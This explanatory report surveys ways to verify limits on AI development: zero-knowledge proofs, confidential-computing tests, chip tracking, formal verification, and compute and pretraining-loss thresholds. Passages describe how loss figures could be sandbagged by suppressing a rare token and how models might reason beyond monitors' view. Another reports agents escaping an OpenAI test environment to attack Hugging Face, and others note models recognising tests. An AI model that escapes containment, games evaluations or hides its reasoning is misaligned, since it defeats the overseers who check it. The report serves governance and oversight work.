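All three methods also make it riskier to tamper with the hardware, since tampering takes engineers. Their weakness is that a government can confine a violation to a small, carefully vetted group. One person might be enough to retrain a filtered model for a day. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about even large projects.

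### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights or data without revealing them. It then proves that a certain calculation on the committed numbers gave a certain result. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and faking one is computationally infeasible. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing systems into those that prove that a model gave a certain answer, those that prove each step of training, and those that prove only some property of the training.

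Proving that a model computed an answer correctly is possible but slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and lets the checker examine a randomly chosen path through it. But each proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and reveals some of the model's weights.

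Proving every step of training is much harder. *zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma say it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly three hours per update, and a large run has many thousands of updates.

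Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, because developers can freeze most of the model and train a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a developer used only examples from an approved, committed dataset and skipped no updates, without revealing the examples. Such a proof comes close to supporting a claim about filtered data for the last stage of training. Someone must still check that the approved dataset is clean, because the proof shows only that the developer used it.

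*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a result of training rather than the training steps. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Generating the main parts of the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. In principle, an auditor could confirm that a secret model predicts virology texts badly. But poor prediction is weak evidence of a durable limit, because in the DETER experiments the model that appeared to have the least knowledge had little extra protection once fine-tuning began.

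*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training does not hide the training method, because the checker has to know which method the proof is about. For a leading developer, the method may be as sensitive as the data.

### Tests inside secure hardware

A cheaper way to protect secrets is to run the tests on a machine that neither side can misuse. With confidential computing, the developer sends in its encrypted model and the inspector sends encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts the model and questions only for a program that both sides have examined, and the program might release only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

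Rival states may not trust the chip. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a small cluster in a room with two sets of guards. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, so they know that the tests run properly. The developer controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people on their way out, so it knows how much information leaves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar but larger facility, a data centre that both sides have verified.

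A fixed set of tests reveals very little confidential information, but a developer may learn to pass the tests. Human inspectors who adapt their questions are harder to fool, though each intermediate result they see reveals a little more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, because inspectors could wipe an AI's memory afterwards.

### Hidden and scattered computing

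None of these checks on declared work helps if the real work is done elsewhere. Satellite images, including infrared ones that pick up waste heat, can reveal a large data centre, but an owner might put one underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of building. Baker and colleagues would prefer inspectors to record each chip's owner and location from the factory to its destruction, and visit a random sample of chips to confirm the records.

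Tracing chips is difficult because so many already exist. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The 32,000 chips in the worked example are 0.8% of that, so even a register that traced 99% of one year's chips could miss enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Suppliers, builders and maintenance staff would be useful witnesses, because a secret data centre needs all of them.

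A developer could also spread a run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might save a great deal of work by ignoring data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. It adds that progress in distributed training undermines this approach, because small clusters could carry out a large run together. If the run in the example were divided equally among 320 sites, each would need only 100 chips.

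Harack and colleagues assume the worst case, in which scattered training works almost as well as training in one place, so inspectors have to cover small data centres too. They still judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computing, but only after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres as well as the jointly verified site. If people could train powerful models on thousands of ordinary home computers, monitoring AI chips would no longer be enough. Baker and colleagues would then fall back on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, since a network of that size would need many accomplices.

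## Mathematical proof that a system stays within its limits

A mathematical proof can rule out cheating, while sampled re-runs, power readings and interviews only make it risky. A proof that a program never does a certain thing holds for every input, including the secret trigger of a planted backdoor that no test would find. Anyone can check the proof by computer without trusting the person who wrote it. In principle this is the strongest kind of built-in limit, though its value depends on exactly what the proof covers.

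### Proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a written specification. Chips would check the proof first and would not run code without one. The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they are hard to find. One checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of code.

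Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the finished systems would be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to reason about. They would use neural networks to discover good methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a simple example in which software analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote a program to do the same task, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has done this for a system like a chatbot.

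*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and consider only the top three levels strong enough.

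A verifier can check each of an AI's outputs without examining its internals. For example, an untrusted model might propose a plan for a power grid, and a small trusted program would block the plan unless it came with a valid proof. This avoids the difficulty of proving things about a neural network, but the limit is then built into the surrounding system rather than the model. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the checker, unless the chips were built to require it.

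### A worked example

Suppose a water tank has its rim at 10 metres. Once a minute, a controller reads the water level h and lets in enough water to raise it by u metres. Over the same minute, people draw off d metres, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The level a minute later is

h′ = h + u − d

This equation, with the range for d, is the world model. The specification is that the level never exceeds 9 metres. The controller is a neural network with two units, each of which outputs zero whenever its input is negative:

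u = max(0, 9 − h) − max(0, 8 − h)

The proof goes through the cases in which each unit is on or off:

- At 8 metres or below, both units are on and u is 1, so the level rises to at most 9.
- Between 8 and 9 metres, only the first unit is on and u is 9 − h, so the level rises to at most 9.
- At exactly 9 metres, both units are off and u is 0.

A tank that starts at or below 9 metres is therefore still at or below that level a minute later, and by the same reasoning after every later minute. The proof covers infinitely many water levels, which testing cannot do. It also covers every pattern of water use within the stated range, so nobody has to predict which pattern will occur.

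The proof bounds the controller's output, but it assumes that the equation describes the tank. If rain adds 0.2 metres a minute and nobody draws any water, a tank at 9 metres reaches its rim in five minutes. If the sensor reads 1.5 metres too low, the controller can add enough water to reach 10.5 metres, which is above the rim. The tank can overflow in both cases even though the proof contains no error.

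Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for a faulty model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the world model has a one in 10,000 chance of error each minute, the proof guarantees an 87% chance of staying safe for a day and 36% for a week. The true chance could be much higher, but the proof can't show that. A limit meant to last for years needs an extremely reliable world model.

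### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes argue that this theorem makes it impossible to prove that an AI system stays within its limits.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print a forbidden text. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P ever finishes, by checking a new program that runs P silently and then prints the forbidden text. The new program prints the text exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

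Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, as in the tank example, and checkers that reject everything they cannot prove safe. Such a checker rejects some harmless programs, and developers have to write their code with the proof in mind, as they do with proof-carrying code. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so in principle someone could check every possible input of limited length. The theorem is more of an obstacle when an AI writes and runs its own programs.

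Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, because computers have a finite number of states. They add that a powerful AI might find that way. The first claim is right in principle, since a list of every state of a finite machine would amount to a proof. But the list could be far too long to write down. So a system can be safe even if no one can prove it, and failing to find a proof does not show that the system has a flaw.

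### The cost of verifying a neural network

The tank's controller has two units, so it has four on-off combinations, one of which cannot occur. A network with n such units can have up to 2^n combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Good software can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. In 2017 a team at Stanford University verified networks of 300 units from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It also proved that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

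Approximate methods are faster but can fail to prove limits that actually hold. One simple method works out the range of each unit separately. For water levels from 0 to 9 metres, the tank's first unit gives between 0 and 9 and its second between 0 and 8, so the method puts u between −8 and 9, although u is always between 0 and 1. The method never gives a false guarantee, but this range is too wide to prove that the tank is safe, and in a large network the overestimate can grow from layer to layer.

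A language model has billions of weights. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis argues that even a small language model is far too big for verification tools. Chips also round their arithmetic, so a proof that treats the weights as exact numbers may not hold for the model as it runs.

### "Cannot help build a weapon"

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a precise statement to prove. For a chatbot it might look like this:

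for every prompt x, the answer f(x) is not in W

Here W is the set of answers that would help someone build a weapon, and nobody knows how to define it. The same paragraph might be useless to a novice but give an expert the information they were missing. A user could also split a dangerous question into 20 harmless ones, so that no single answer belongs in W.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar problem of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could use a simpler stand-in, such as a list of banned terms, but people and AI systems under pressure to get around a stand-in tend to find harmful advice that it allows.

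How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesis machine safe depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to build a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because the specification can list them. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and want a machine that will not operate without a proof of safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A proof covering listed pathogens is achievable but would not cover new ones, which people fear AI could help design.

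Limits on quantity are much easier to specify than limits on what a model knows. Dalrymple and colleagues list making AI chips that provably work only in one geographic area, or only for a fixed time, among the tasks that need no complex specification. Proof may therefore be more useful for meters and location locks than for limits on a model's knowledge.

### The dispute over world models

Critics also doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone must still show that the model matches reality. The talk recommends working out directly what could go wrong instead. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe general AI would need an infeasible amount of computing. Goertzel adds that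 a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant.

The worry about physics seems the weaker of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate wherever AI systems are likely to operate. They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This helps outside inspectors, who can dispute a written assumption.

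Proponents also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This does not follow so easily, because the AI's predictions may be encoded in its weights in a form that nobody can audit. The verifier also has to cover every possible plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for every way a person might act, just as the tank proof allows for every pattern of water use. This works for a tank because people can draw only a limited amount of water. But if a chatbot's users might do anything with an answer, hardly any answer is provably safe.

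### Proofs written by AI

In 2023, the labour of writing proofs was a serious obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet verify code without human help, though they hoped it soon could.

AI has since become much better at writing proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

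According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), checks showed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem matched the original hypothesis, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof. Readers can still trust the result because a small program called the kernel checks the logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

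Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Inspectors who received a proof from a rival state could do the same, using a checker written in their own country. Chip attestation offers no comparable protection, because it always requires trust in the chip's maker.

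AI has also proved properties of software that people use. In November 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced proofs about the encryption code of Signal, a messaging app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents first wrote a formal description of the processor and operating system, which served as the world model. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the compiled program follows it. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. By comparison, the 2009 proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, took people roughly 20 person-years.

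The Indian Express's *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the work took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. The proof failed on older versions of Signal because of security flaws that Signal had already fixed. Failed proofs can therefore help find flaws, at least when the specification is good.

AI has thus largely removed the labour of finding and writing proofs, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. This was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already stated it formally, and it needed no model of the physical world. "Cannot help build a weapon" has no agreed formal statement, and whether a system meets that limit depends on people, laboratories and biology.

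AI also cannot find a short proof where none exists. If a network's good behaviour depends on billions of weights that follow no simple pattern, every proof of it might be impossibly long. One hope is the neural certificate, a compact mathematical object that AI finds by training and a small program then checks. In the tank example, the fact that the level never passes 9 metres serves the same purpose.

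### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has put £59 million into this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, the original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its work mathematically.

The programme has since stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary leading models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

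ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get an equally capable model without one. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

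The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for teams that build verified security products, while other teams attack the results. Verified software should make AI-assisted hacking harder, but it does not limit what any AI system can do.

Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also raises the problem of showing that a proof applies to the system in question. A customer of a closed model could check a proof and still not know whether the company was running the program it described. Chip attestation could help connect the proof to the running system, and zero-knowledge proofs could let the company keep the program secret.

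### Systems without goals

Another kind of built-in limit restricts the type of system instead of its knowledge or computing power. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would use probabilities to represent uncertainty. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own and would not make plans to achieve goals.

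Such a system might be easy to turn into an agent. As *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out, someone can ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have it answer in robot commands. A program of a few lines can carry out the commands, report what happened and ask again, without changing the model's weights. According to the talk, this loop is the only real difference between a tool and an agent.

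An outsider therefore could not confirm from the weights alone that a Scientist AI would stay non-agentic once someone connected it to tools. Training records might show that the developer never rewarded it for achieving things in the world, and tests might find no sign of goals, although a capable model could hide them. Neither would show what the model was connected to after release. Inspectors could examine the connections and logs on a company's own servers, but that is an external control. If the weights were open, anyone could write the loop that connects the model to tools and run it on their own computer, where inspectors would be unlikely to see it.

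Bengio also proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The blocking rule is well suited to proof, because "no action goes ahead unless the estimate is below 1%" is a simple statement about software. The proof would not show whether the estimates are accurate.

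Dalrymple and colleagues describe a narrower system that would be easier to check. It would learn only mathematics and computer science, and its only contact with the outside world would be a proof checker that adds correct results to a library. An inspector would need to examine only that channel, though even proof files can carry malicious code. Demand for such a system may be limited, because Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general-purpose model.

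## Ceilings set by number: training compute and pretraining loss

A large part of the appeal of single-number limits is that they can be stated formally without a world model or a definition of harm. "Used at most 10^25 operations in training" is one example, whereas "cannot help build a weapon" has no agreed formal statement. Laws in Europe and California use training compute, and OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. These are external controls, and both numbers are proxies for what a model can do.

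### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer may still release it, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

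California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a safety report with each new model above that threshold and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law caps training compute, whereas Keep the Future Human proposes a limit of 10^27 operations.

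Compute has a practical advantage over any test of ability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The weakness is the link between compute and ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to greater ability, just as the leading companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering.

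Under both laws, developers count their own training compute, so outsiders depend on estimates and on what companies tell them. In early 2025, Anthropic contacted the AI writer Ethan Mollick to correct an article he had published, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) quotes the correction, for which Anthropic is the only source.

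### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these included models that set performance records. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

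"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models probably used more compute. Nesov, an outsider, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. After the company's one-sentence disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models when used alone, and that relying on it had already left one serious incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.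 Most were running an internal OpenAI research model.

Anthropic had supported California's figure as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals' because it believes its training is more efficient. A company is more credible when it argues for a rule that would burden it. But Anthropic is guessing about its rivals' efficiency, since they keep their figures secret too.

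### What efficiency does to a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They used the scale to estimate how fast training becomes more efficient, and the answer was about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the operations needed for a fixed level of ability after t years are

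C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6^t

The table starts from 10^26 operations and uses the same chip assumptions as the earlier worked example, in which 32,000 H100s finish a run of that size in 90 days.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

If the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that now takes exactly California's threshold of 10^26 operations would fall below Europe's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. After two years it would need roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, and the 890 chips required would draw about 0.6 megawatts instead of 22, which is much easier to hide. The sixfold rate is an average across many tests and may be wrong for a particular skill. At threefold a year, the ability would need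 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, still a ninefold drop.

A fixed threshold therefore loosens every year. Both laws let regulators lower it, but a lower threshold also catches developers with poor methods and weak models. By then, the threshold is a weaker indicator of danger than it was when lawmakers chose it.

Compute and ability had stopped rising together before Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Keeping to the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 operations and at least 200,000 GPUs. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and OpenAI needed its chips for other work. Epoch's researchers considered this a pause in scaling rather than its end.

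The problem is more serious for international agreements, because verification relies on large clusters being visible. Plan A, a proposal described by backslashN, would publish all advances in training methods on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need under 10^26 operations, small unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that the timing depends on the level at which dangerous abilities begin. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. That is a fair correction for 2026, but at the rate in the table it delays the problem by only a year or two.

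### How pretraining loss works

A loss limit avoids this erosion because it measures the result of pretraining instead of the compute used. If a better method produces a better text predictor with fewer chips, the loss is still lower.

To measure loss, a developer takes text the model did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is

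L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, so the loss L is also called log-perplexity. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 to the four tokens of a passage. The penalties are 0.11, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average is 0.83. Perplexity is then 2.3, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the token with a probability of 0.1.

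### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal codebase. Pachocki argued that nearly all the hard-to-predict new abilities come from pretraining, while later stages mostly draw them out. The percentages in the table are e^−L, where L is the loss. They show the typical probability a model gives to the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

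| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative results in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking proofs |
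| Next stage | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Ten percentage points separate the first ChatGPT from a model that solves famous open problems. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but we wouldn't know how dangerous a model at that limit would be, so the case for it rests on caution before entering unfamiliar territory.

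The next stage may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI evaluator METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation. But AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and Pachocki thinks it could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

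Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Such an agreement among competitors carries legal risk in the United States because, as Holland & Knight explain, courts could treat it as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation.

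Pachocki lists four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test text and different mixes of training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability and leaves the loss unchanged.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible, since some text is inherently unpredictable.

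Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how big a step a limit allows. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger increases in intelligence.

Pretraining losses are hard to compare partly because developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If one developer's software cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested such a measure, bits per byte, in a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi. Microsoft had just reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test text, which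 it used with OpenAI's permission. That score could be compared with OpenAI's because both companies cut text into tokens in the same way.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thinks that a limit based on loss would miss reinforcement learning, that companies could game it, and that it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

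OpenAI's own models provide the clearest evidence of what pretraining loss does not measure. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives both sets of figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
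| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

The capability scores are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic obtained them under different test settings. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a range about seven points wide, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is unlikely to be noise. Epoch AI also found that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began using reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining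 loss barely changed over much of that period.

A faster fall in loss may also not bring faster gains in capability. Since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster than before, but Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited by thezvi, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a result of how the loss was measured, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text.

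The third drawback is that a company that has reached the ceiling has an incentive to keep improving its product through reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward may teach a model to chase its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan has some evidence that bigger pretrained models are the safer choice. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These differences are small, and Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

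Kaplan does concede to Pachocki that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Limiting pretraining may therefore keep models easier to monitor, but it may also encourage the kind of training that makes monitoring more necessary. No published evidence settles which effect is larger.

Much of Kaplan's criticism applies to a cap on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Both want several measurements and differ mainly over which should count most. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model, but a company may use its strongest models internally for months before release. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work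 inside the company, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computing power among the figures they would monitor.

### Who could check a loss figure

Customers cannot measure pretraining loss, because it describes the base model and companies sell the finished model made from it. The checker needs the base model, a trustworthy test text and some assurance that the company has no better model elsewhere. The test text seems the easiest of these to get. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that a reasonable third party could make a shared one without much trouble. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm a model's loss on passages the auditor picked without revealing the model, though so far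 only for models much smaller than the leading ones.

The harder problem is that a ceiling gives companies a reason to sandbag, or make their models look less capable than they are. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a loss limit, a company that wants to keep building has a commercial motive to make its model seem a poor predictor.

Making a capable model's loss look worse would not be difficult. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, since a single token with a probability of zero makes the average loss infinite. A subtler version could produce a loss that looks ordinary. Suppose a rare symbol makes up one token in 1,000, and the developer makes the model give it a probability of 10^−26. The loss on each of those tokens is about 60, which adds 0.06 to the average. A model with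 a true loss of 0.76 would then measure 0.82, back on the safe side of Pachocki's 0.80, and would lose only its ability to write that symbol.

An auditor could catch this by looking at the loss token by token. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler tricks, so they want technically skilled auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and to train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. This kind of training also exposed one of the models that hid its abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. Without such auditors, they say, the limit depends on the companies' good faith.

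Even honest auditors would disagree about some cases. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once or change how its software splits text, and either could alter the score with no intent to deceive. It might also add training data that worsens the loss in a way that further training cannot easily undo. Larsen and colleagues doubt there is always a clear fact about what counts as gaming, so someone with authority would have to rule on disputes.

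### Progress stored behind a ceiling

An overhang is progress that builds up unused behind a limit and can arrive all at once when the limit is removed. How much builds up depends on whether the limit is on compute or loss. Under a cap on compute, a company can use a better training method to make its next model more capable immediately, so that progress doesn't build up. Under a cap on loss, the company cannot use the method to build a better predictor, so the gain goes unused while the cap is in place.

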